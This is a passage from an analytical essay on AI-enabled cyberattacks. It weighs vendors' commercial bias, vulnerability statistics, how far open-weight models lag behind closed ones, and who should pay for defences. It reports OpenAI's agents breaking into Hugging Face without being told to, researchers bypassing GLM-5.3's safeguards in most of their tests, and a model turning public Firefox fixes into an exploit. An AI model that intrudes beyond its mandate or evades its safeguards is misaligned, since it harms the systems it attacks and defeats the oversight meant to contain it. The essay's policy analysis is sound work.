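Chris Hughes, a vice-president at Noma Security, which protects companies' AI systems, stated the criticism most plainly. He told Alger, who collected reactions to the letter for a trade magazine, that many signatories have an incentive to make cybersecurity a business priority because it brings them revenue. He thought they were playing on fear to some extent. But he also expected AI to be used in widespread attacks, and doubted that businesses would take security seriously without stronger pressure from markets and regulators.

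Gallagher, the Viakoo vice-president who accused the developers of shifting liability, said that a developer releasing ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". This is harsher than the facts justify, because an arsonist starts fires on purpose. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but nobody had told them to. A fairer comparison would be a company that makes both petrol and fire extinguishers. It doesn't want fires, but it sells more extinguishers when people fear fires. Gallagher still accepted the letter's main point, that defences need urgent work.

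Gary McGraw had made a milder version of the complaint in April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. McGraw co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies how to secure AI systems. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, quotes him as saying that security "loves a good story with a flaming pile of broken stuff" and firefighters on the way. He warned that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can tell stories that go beyond reality. He added that nobody had needed to panic when software spread through the economy in the 1990s, and he was optimistic that engineers would learn to secure AI too.

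Hughes and Gallagher work for Noma and Viakoo, which both sell security. Neither company appears among the verified signatories, so criticising the letter carried little risk for them and may have brought them some attention. Gallagher also asked for money for his own line of business. Hughes's remark deserves more weight, because he admitted a bias in his own trade even though Noma would also benefit from more spending on security.

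### What a conflict of interest proves

Advice from someone who profits from it deserves less trust, and how much less depends on what the adviser would have said if the danger were not real. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI attacks will become a serious danger to her hospital. A disinterested expert would warn her in 90 cases out of 100 if the danger were real, and in 10 out of 100 if it weren't. After hearing the expert's warning, she should put the probability of danger at 90 per cent, because 90 of every 100 such warnings would be correct.

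A seller would also warn her in 90 cases out of 100 if the danger were real, but a seller who wants her business might still warn her in 60 cases out of 100 if the danger weren't real. The seller's warning should therefore raise her estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent (90 divided by 150).

A security company's interest in selling its products makes its warnings less informative, but it isn't evidence that they are false. If a buyer thinks a threat is 50 per cent likely to be real, and the company would warn her either way, the warning gives her no reason to change her estimate. She can learn more from people who have nothing to sell, or from what sellers say and do when it costs them money.

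If commercial interest has skewed the companies' advice, their publications would probably exaggerate the threat, recommend products over cheap repairs, and avoid discussing limits on the release of AI models. Each of these could also have an honest explanation. For example, a company that believes dangerous capabilities will spread whatever it does would see little point in limiting release, even if it had no security products to sell.

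### Whether they exaggerate the threat

In June 2026, the cryptographer and widely read security writer Bruce Schneier criticized Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", since almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic refused to release details. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models.

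His complaint about secrecy was reasonable, though Anthropic had some reason to hold details back, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But his denial went further than he could support, since, as one of his readers replied, he couldn't know how Mythos compared with other models without the data he was accusing Anthropic of withholding.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has tried to check Anthropic's figures against public records. In April its researcher Patrick Garrity searched the CVE catalogue and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers. VulnCheck reported that only one was explicitly tied to Glasswing, though many findings were still secret until patched. In June, ten flaws on Anthropic's public list had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without publication, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability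 Disclosure Ledger* (2026).

Anthropic later extended the list to 2,736 entries, but its figures were still inconsistent, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The company's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the list showed 202. Anthropic usually waits before publishing a patched flaw, which may explain part of the gap, but not why one of its records contained 82 CVE numbers and another only 70. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the records and nobody had reviewed them properly. That looks more like carelessness than salesmanship, since the list made Anthropic's results look worse than the dashboard did.

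Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of its findings were real, because the list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed flaws (202). This comparison is unfair to Anthropic because a maintainer can reject a bad report in an afternoon, whereas a patch can take weeks. The 247 entries are 9 per cent of all 2,736, which is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's claim were right, though the company may yet withdraw more.

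Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. At that rate, for every thousand flaws that Claude considers serious, maintainers would consider about 560 serious. Anthropic had relied on Claude's ratings when it announced thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so its early publicity probably exaggerated. However, maintainers may be lenient about their own code, and Anthropic has admitted that Claude overrates severity. It also publishes the ratings that Garrity used.

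An AI model can overrate the flaws it finds and still be very good at finding them. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June. That was more than three times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement, and Epoch AI has since put the increase at more than 3.5 times. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, up from a record 206 in June. Companies have little reason to invent defects in their own products, although Microsoft also has an AI flaw-finding tool to promote. This evidence and the intrusion at Hugging Face leave little doubt that the capability is real, and Schneier's denial looks mistaken.

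It is less clear how often attackers exploit the flaws that AI finds. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication, about 200, had also barely changed since 2024. He judged AI's abilities "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but did not think the risk was imaginary.

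VulnCheck has an interest in this conclusion because it sells information about which flaws attackers use, and it gains if customers believe that most of the flaws AI finds can wait. The sample is also small, and its 14 cases would fit an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. CyberScoop adds that none of the main AI programmes for finding flaws ran for the whole half-year, since Glasswing began in April and Daybreak in May.

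A larger problem is that Garrity counted only flaws that AI had discovered. Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered, and those flaws would not be among the 14. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Faster attackers would shorten that time, though Garrity doesn't attribute the drop to AI.

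Not every seller exaggerated. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells information about threats, reported in September that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible in the first half of the year, but that most still added AI to existing methods and did not run autonomously. Mastercard, which bought Recorded Future in 2024, had signed the letter about a week earlier. A more alarming report would have helped sales, so this one is fairly good evidence about those six months. The signatories were forecasting the months that followed. They may yet prove right, but the PHP emergency in October ended without the mass website hacks that many people feared.

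### Whether they favour what they sell

Commercial bias should be easiest to see where customers can either buy a product or change a setting. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, oversees a basic security standard, Cyber Essentials, that provides an independent comparison. It requires organisations to use firewalls, configure their systems securely, install updates, control user access, and protect against malicious software. Most of the August letter's advice to organisations has an equivalent in the standard.

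| What the signatories recommend | Equivalent in Cyber Essentials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the most dangerous weaknesses first | Install security updates promptly | Staff time and interruptions to service |
| Remove excess permissions and control access strictly | Limit who has an account and what it can do | Staff time |
| Correct faulty settings | Configure systems securely | Staff time |
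| Upgrade or replace old systems | Remove software that its maker no longer supports | New software and equipment |
| Use cheaper AI models widely and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems | None | Fees to AI companies |

American government advice is similar. In a directive this year, CISA, the cybersecurity agency, recommended ranking repairs by risk and patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, according to Garrity. Only the last row of the table clearly favours the sellers. The technique in that row is missing from Cyber Essentials, but this is weak evidence against it, because a minimum standard for small businesses would not include a new and demanding technique even if it worked well.

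Still, the letter OpenAI published gives AI much more attention than cheap repairs. The signatories want AI models in every organisation, in security companies' products and in public services. They don't mention backups, which let a hospital restore its files after criminals have encrypted them. They refer to "weak authentication" without telling anyone to change a default password, although American inspectors had found water utilities that had never changed theirs. As flyingpenguin points out, OpenAI's own agents combined previously unknown flaws in the July intrusion with login details that had already leaked onto the internet. Replacing those details would have cost almost nothing.

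The letter's request to governments serves the sellers' interests most directly. The signatories ask governments to pay for cyber defence and to speed up "trusted access programs", which let vetted organisations use powerful AI models for hacking tests and repairs. OpenAI already runs such a programme, and in August it divided Daybreak into two tiers for approved customers. If a government gave a water utility money for its defences and the utility spent it on Daybreak, public money would go to OpenAI. The letter doesn't recommend Daybreak or any other product, but the blog is right that some of the companies asking for faster access sell it.

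As a free alternative, flyingpenguin recommends Wirken, an open-source program that lets an organisation control how AI agents connect to models, including models on its own computers. A utility would still need staff to install and maintain it, and small utilities are usually short of such staff.

Individual security companies show the bias more openly. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells systems that lure and trap intruders, told Alger that the best defence would be to engage attackers "bot-on-bot inside the perimeter". The day after the letter appeared, 1Password (2026) explained its decision to sign and linked the appeal to its own work on securing AI agents. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security began with cheaper measures, saying that protecting AI models means little until an organisation has secured its accounts, permissions and settings. He then recommended monitoring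 web and automated traffic, which is what Cequence sells.

### Whether they play down limits on release

A guide for hospitals doesn't need to discuss when developers should release their models, because hospitals can't control that. Cyber Essentials doesn't discuss it either. The signatories of the August letter address one part of it to AI companies, but even there they don't ask anyone to delay a model. Elsewhere they say that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive". TechInformed reports that OpenAI had published its full technical account of the Hugging Face intrusion only the day before the letter.

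OpenAI had taken a similar position in April, in a plan called *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense*, the plan argued that powerful cyber models would spread beyond a few laboratories, so trusted defenders should get them faster than attackers could adapt. Vetting defenders is a limit on release, and it is the kind that costs a developer least, because the vetted organisations can become paying customers.

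Security professionals have gone further and campaigned against a restriction. In June, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked the US government to lift export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. More than 40 people signed it, led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, according to GMT8 Press (2026). The signatories argued that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers, and that the problems Amazon's researchers had raised also existed in other leading models.

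Some signatories ran security companies, which would have lost access to a valuable tool. Others worked for companies such as Adobe and Zoom, which need to protect their own products and had less to gain from selling security. The signatories also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future, so they did not oppose every restriction.

CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to want models with even fewer restrictions. When it announced that it had joined an industry alliance, the company argued that AI security on a global scale requires open models, which companies can adapt to their own uses and run efficiently. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it or stop criminals from adapting it too. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike also stressed the value of the most advanced closed models.

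Some people with nothing to sell also doubt that safeguards on models will be enough. Apostol Vassilev works on AI security at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. He told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to defeat it, and advised businesses to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. He also wanted companies to keep updating their guardrails. His advice is good independent support for hardening, but it doesn't excuse leaving the option of delaying a release out of the letter.

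That omission is harder to explain because Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had paused training on Astra less than three weeks before publishing the letter. Delays like these cost money, so they are better evidence of what the companies believe than an open letter is. The companies would not have accepted them if they thought limits were pointless, so the omission fits commercial bias better than an honest belief that restraint achieves nothing. The letter may also have left out anything contentious because it had to satisfy more than 100 organisations.

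### What the sellers can reply

Security companies can argue that they have the expertise to do the work. CrowdStrike reports that with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models it produced more than 2,400 findings across 43 products within days, though not all of them are confirmed vulnerabilities. Garrity recounts that of five flaws Mythos flagged in curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. But few hospitals could have produced a list like CrowdStrike's or sorted through it.

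A hospital could still get advice on which security products to buy from someone who doesn't sell them. In the United States, that is partly the job of CISA's field advisers, though the government wants to reduce their number. An adviser who tells a utility to change its passwords before buying an AI tool could save it more money than the tool costs.

Google can also say that it would want better security even if it sold none. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), more than it paid for Wiz. Most of this year's investment is going into AI infrastructure (CTech, 2026). Google runs open-source software on its own systems, and an attacker who found a flaw in that software could use it against Google as well as a small business.

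This interest is a good reason to trust Google's repairs to software that it shares with everyone else, such as FFmpeg. It is a weaker reason to trust Google's advice about a village pump, because a break-in there would not harm Google. A utility should therefore be more careful with a developer's advice about the utility's equipment than a maintainer needs to be with a patch for a shared library.

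Some of what the companies offer is free or cheap. Open-source projects pay nothing for the patches that Google's CodeMender writes, and OpenAI has promised to subsidise Daybreak for some defenders, including infrastructure operators. A volunteer maintainer who accepts a free patch is unlikely ever to become a paying customer, so the company has little commercial reason to offer it beyond publicity. A hospital that builds its defences around a subsidised tool, however, may find it expensive to switch later, so it should ask beforehand how long the subsidy lasts and what the tool will cost afterwards.

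## The reply that defences are needed whatever one developer does

Suppose critics proved that hardening leaves hospitals with costs they didn't cause, that it tempts developers to relax, and that the companies recommending it profit from it. A hospital manager would still have to decide whether to patch her computers, and she would probably still patch them. Supporters of hardening make this their main reply, and the argument goes roughly like this:

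1. Attackers will get dangerous AI capabilities from somebody, whether a rival company, a state or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control.
2. A single developer that holds back therefore changes little.
3. The weaknesses that attackers use, such as old bugs and default passwords, were there before AI.
4. So hardening is worth paying for whatever any one developer does.

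Critics can accept that society needs defences whatever one developer does. They have more reason to object when a developer uses this argument to decide how careful it should be, or who should pay for the defences.

### Why restraint may not be enough

Bernardi and colleagues point to the falling cost of training. They cite estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would apply to more small companies each year, and eventually perhaps to private individuals. Developers also disagree about safeguards. Mistral, a French company, has released some models without them so that users can work out their own moderation. Some countries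 will probably not require safeguards even if others do.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. A government can watch the most advanced models by following the few companies with enough chips to train them. Stopping anyone from having a model that could help a novice hack the power grid is much harder, because the cost of reaching that level of ability keeps falling. Often only a couple of years pass between when a capability requires a world-class computing cluster and when it is possible on a laptop with a gaming chip.

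She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. In between, governments and companies could teach infrastructure operators what to expect, build the newest AI abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. She supports better forecasting, which would start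 the buffer earlier, and limited delays to release, which would end it later.

She doesn't promise that this will work. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might take too long to change. A water utility can need months to install a patch, so one repair could use up most of a short buffer. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

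The same disagreement became a public exchange in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for arguing that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet. He agreed that the economy still looked normal, with unemployment under 5 per cent and average growth. But he worried that AI able to improve itself could develop frightening abilities quickly enough to strain laws and governments. He thought that if AI is not normal, governments might have to block the sale of products they consider too dangerous.

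Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They consider a restriction on releases "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies rather than the criminals responsible, and bypasses normal law-making. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think hostile states can match the best models within months. A government serious about stopping the spread would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, and then even paid access to capable ones.

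Kapoor and Narayanan prefer what they call resilience, and their main precedent is the internet. When worms began spreading through networks, companies paid people to report bugs, improved browsers and patched faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, the automatic bug-finders that Google's OSS-Fuzz runs, have long tested software on a scale no human could match, and defenders adopted them because they were free. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

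Their precedent applies well to hacking, because defenders know roughly what hackers want to do. It is less useful against an ability nobody has foreseen, which is what worries Thompson. Toner's buffer has the same limit, since it begins with a forecast. But a government can't ban an unforeseen ability either, unless it slows down AI in general, which would require the broad powers Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

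They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to end up with restrictions that cost more and achieve less. The proposed cuts to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, suggest this warning is realistic.

Several papers support hardening with arguments that don't depend on what rival developers do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that even 99 per cent reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. If criminals made 10,000 attempts to misuse a model, 100 would get through. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that, for some models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless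 ones. Jackson (2026), of the research institute RAND, uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that complicated and tightly connected systems will have "normal accidents" however many safety devices people add.

These are good arguments for having defences outside the model. They don't justify a developer weakening its own safeguards, and the papers don't recommend that. Mengesha still puts prevention first for risks to humanity's survival, and Großmann wants technical work on AI systems to complement political and social measures rather than replace them.

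### How soon attackers catch up

The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway is incomplete without a date. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Commenting on this call in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle".

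Several studies have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, and on simulated company networks. Breaking into one of these networks requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed a newer model on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability by finding the first day on which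 a public closed model had reached the open model's score.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Best open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
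| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The lag in hacking is therefore about four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Barry's later figure is at the top of the new range, but his index and AISI's tests differ too much to show that the gap has widened again.

The three-month lag in general ability may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. That would make the true lag behind the laboratories longer, but a criminal can't use an unreleased model without stealing it.

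When AI improves this fast, a lead of a few months makes a substantial difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months ahead can manage tasks almost twice as long, and one seven months ahead almost three times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend in April.

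An attacker needs only a model that is good enough, though, not the best one. Researchers at Anthropic concluded in September that open-weight models were now good enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete working attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai released the weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

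Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to make its rival look reckless. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI had found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks SaferAI set it. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models.

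*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 analysed repairs to Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. Defenders who publish a repair must now assume that somebody will turn it into an exploit within days.

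So the claim holds in cybersecurity, with a delay of around half a year. The evidence for biology is weaker. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind on biology tasks, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which can't be downloaded.

Open-weight models also provide good evidence that many of the weaknesses predate AI. By Z.ai's own count, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. But a flaw that nobody could find for 40 years did little harm in that time, and it became urgent when a model could find it.

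### The invented example with rivals

In the invented example, an attack would do $100 million of harm, safeguards cost the developer $4 million and hardening costs the public $10 million. Safeguards were worth their cost because they halved the chance of an attack. Now suppose that several other companies offer equally capable models that are easier to misuse. A criminal refused by one model turns to another, so the developer's safeguards reduce the chance of an attack only from 30 to 28 per cent, or from 12 to 11 per cent if the public has hardened its defences. The costs below are in millions of dollars.

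| Measures taken | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of the measures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Safeguards only | 28% | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Hardening only | 12% | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Both | 11% | 11 | 14 | 25 |

Hardening alone is now the cheapest choice. Safeguards are worth their cost only if they cut the chance of an attack by more than 4 percentage points, and here they cut it by at most 2, so even a developer that bore all the harm itself wouldn't adopt them. Critics fear that hardening will persuade developers to drop their safeguards, but it doesn't have that effect here, because this developer wouldn't have adopted them anyway.

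All of this depends on the rivals having already caught up. Suppose instead that they are some months behind and that the safeguards stay as effective as they originally were until the rivals catch up. In a hardened society, safeguards then cut the yearly chance of an attack by 9 percentage points during the developer's lead and by 1 point afterwards. Over a year, they are worthwhile if the lead lasts longer than four and a half months.

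The measured lag in hacking is four to seven months, a range that spans that line. The line's exact position means nothing because it comes from invented numbers. But a developer that cites its rivals as a reason for weaker safeguards should have to say how far behind those rivals are. If it keeps releasing better models, it may have some ability that nobody else can match for most of the year.

### What a leading developer still controls

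A leading developer can affect when attackers get a capability even if it can't prevent them from getting it. Suppose the 30 and 12 per cent in the example are yearly chances and hardening takes six months. If attackers get the capability on the day hardening starts, the expected harm over the next year is $21 million, of which $15 million falls in the six months before hardening is finished. If defenders have a four-month head start, attackers have the capability for only two months before hardening is finished, and the expected harm in the attackers' first year with it falls to $15 million. The head start therefore reduces expected harm by $6 million, though the example leaves out what ordinary users lose by waiting for the model.

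Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about this length, and Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The debate over restricting the model therefore mattered, although Uren's headline called it moot. Even Z.ai, which published its model's weights, chose when to do so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners during that time.

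Leading developers may also influence how fast others follow. One cheap way to train a model is distillation, which means teaching it to imitate a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a Chinese open-weight model lagged well behind American ones at hacking. If so, followers depend partly on what the leaders' models will output, and a developer that restricts access slows its imitators as well as its customers. If followers instead make their own discoveries, a leader that waits loses some of its lead without delaying anyone else.

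Supporters of the reply can answer that restricting a model also withholds it from most defenders. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai presented its release of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. This argument has some force, since a small utility was never going to be among Anthropic's 50 or so partners. But few small utilities could run GLM-5.3 and act on its findings, while a criminal gang could use it immediately.

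They can also argue that the leading developer's control over a capability is fragile. In April, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could have held the capability back alone. However, OpenAI could still apply safeguards to its model, which nobody can do to an open-weight one.

The last answer is that the delay achieved little because the danger was exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and newsletter writer, argued this in the autumn. He saw little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would be an acceleration rather than a new kind of risk. At the end of October, after the PHP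 emergency and a run of other serious flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

His observation can't settle the matter, because defenders had been repairing software for more than four months when GLM-5.3 arrived. A quiet September could mean that the danger was smaller than people feared or that the head start had worked.

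### If every developer reasons this way

Each developer can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little because others are also building AI, but those others are doing so partly because they reason the same way.

In the same example, with hardening in place and exactly two capable developers, the chance of an attack falls only from 12 to 11 per cent if one developer adopts safeguards, because criminals use the other's model. If both do, criminals have no other capable model to use, and the chance falls to 3 per cent, as it did when there was only one developer. The total cost, including safeguards, is $22 million if neither developer adopts them, $25 million if only one does and $21 million if both do. A developer that wanted the best result for society would therefore adopt safeguards if it trusted its rival to do the same, and not otherwise.

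The gain from cooperating shrinks as the number of developers grows. With three developers, the safeguards cost $12 million and prevent only $9 million of harm, so relying on hardening is cheaper. The size of the harm matters even more. If an attack would cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would be worth paying for safeguards at every developer with up to 22 of them. The reply is therefore strongest when the harm is moderate and there are many developers, and weakest when only a few companies could make a catastrophe possible.

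Some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already take their rivals into account when they set safeguards. Anthropic also allows for lower safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them, according to Mengesha, who calls this a relaxation of commitments. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares that version with other open-weight models and with closed ones, including OpenAI's own o3. This is a careful test of one release, but each release raises the baseline against which companies judge the next. A long series of models could therefore add a great deal in total, even if each added almost nothing to what was already available.

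Claims about rivals can also be false. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toner gave the example of companies that wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and warned that China would supply them if America didn't. She agreed with her interviewer that China couldn't make the chips. Toner believes that dangerous abilities will spread, but she still checks whether a particular rival could step in.

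Mutual distrust makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. A developer could then promise to keep its safeguards as long as its rivals kept theirs, and everyone could see whether it kept that promise.

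Supporters of the reply can answer that two careful companies aren't enough. Any agreement would have to include Chinese developers, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts are still discussing whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. One company that publishes its model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others, and nobody can recall the copies. Hardening protects a hospital whether or not an agreement holds. This is a strong argument against relying on restraint alone. But the leading companies can still gain time by agreeing among themselves, because others are months behind. That time is most useful if defenders are hardening meanwhile.

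### Why needing a defence doesn't settle who pays

If two factories upstream of a town each discharge enough to make its drinking water undrinkable, each can say that the town would need a filter even without its own discharge. Few people would conclude that neither factory owes anything.

The same thing happens in the example with two developers and no hardening. If one adopts safeguards, expected harm falls from $30 million to $28 million, and if both do, it falls to $15 million. A court that charged each developer only for the difference its own choice made would collect $4 million in all, although together they could have prevented $15 million of harm. The other $11 million of preventable harm would fall on hospitals, utilities and their customers.

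How the costs are divided also does not affect whether hardening is worthwhile. When there are rivals, hardening alone costs $22 million in total, including harm. If the developer pays 30 per cent of the harm and the public pays for everything else, the public's share is $18.4 million. If the developer also paid for the hardening, the public's share would fall to $8.4 million, but the total would still be $22 million.

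Some of the best arguments for resilience pass over who should bear the costs. Jackson explicitly sets aside how AI's costs and benefits divide between groups within a country, though he recognises that some people may enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", which is what the critics object to. They also say that restrictions look "morally satisfying" because they mainly burden the companies that create the risks. They see this as a temptation for governments to resist, but the companies' role in creating the risks is also a reason to ask them to contribute to resilience.

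Their principled answer is that the criminal does the harm and the company only builds a tool that someone could misuse, so burdening the company is a serious step. That is a better argument against banning a product than against asking its maker to share the cost of protecting other people from it, especially since the criminal who attacks a hospital can rarely be made to pay. Operators should also pay part of the cost, for repairs they should have made before AI existed.

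There is also a practical reply, which is harder to rebut. A government can charge only the companies it has power over. If American and European authorities charged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the defences, Z.ai might pay nothing, even where criminals had used its model GLM-5.3. The companies with stronger safeguards would then pay for attacks made with a model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers could bypass most of the time.

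## Who should pay, and by what means

Even if developers owe part of the cost of hardening, somebody has to decide how to collect the money and get it to the people doing the work. One can compare the options by asking whether the party that caused the cost pays it, whether the developer still has a reason to maintain its safeguards, whether anyone can administer the arrangement, and how soon the money arrives.

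| Way of paying | Payer matches cause? | Reason to keep safeguards? | Can anyone run it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from developers | Only for those that choose to give | Hardly affected | Easily | Weeks or months |
| Public scorecards | They raise no money themselves | Some, through reputation | Yes, if companies publish enough | Not applicable |
| Levy on AI companies | Roughly | Only if good safeguards lower the bill | Yes, with a clear definition of what to tax | After a new law, then every year |
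| Liability | Closely, if victims can identify the model | Yes, for harm that people can trace | Through the courts, case by case | Usually years after the harm |
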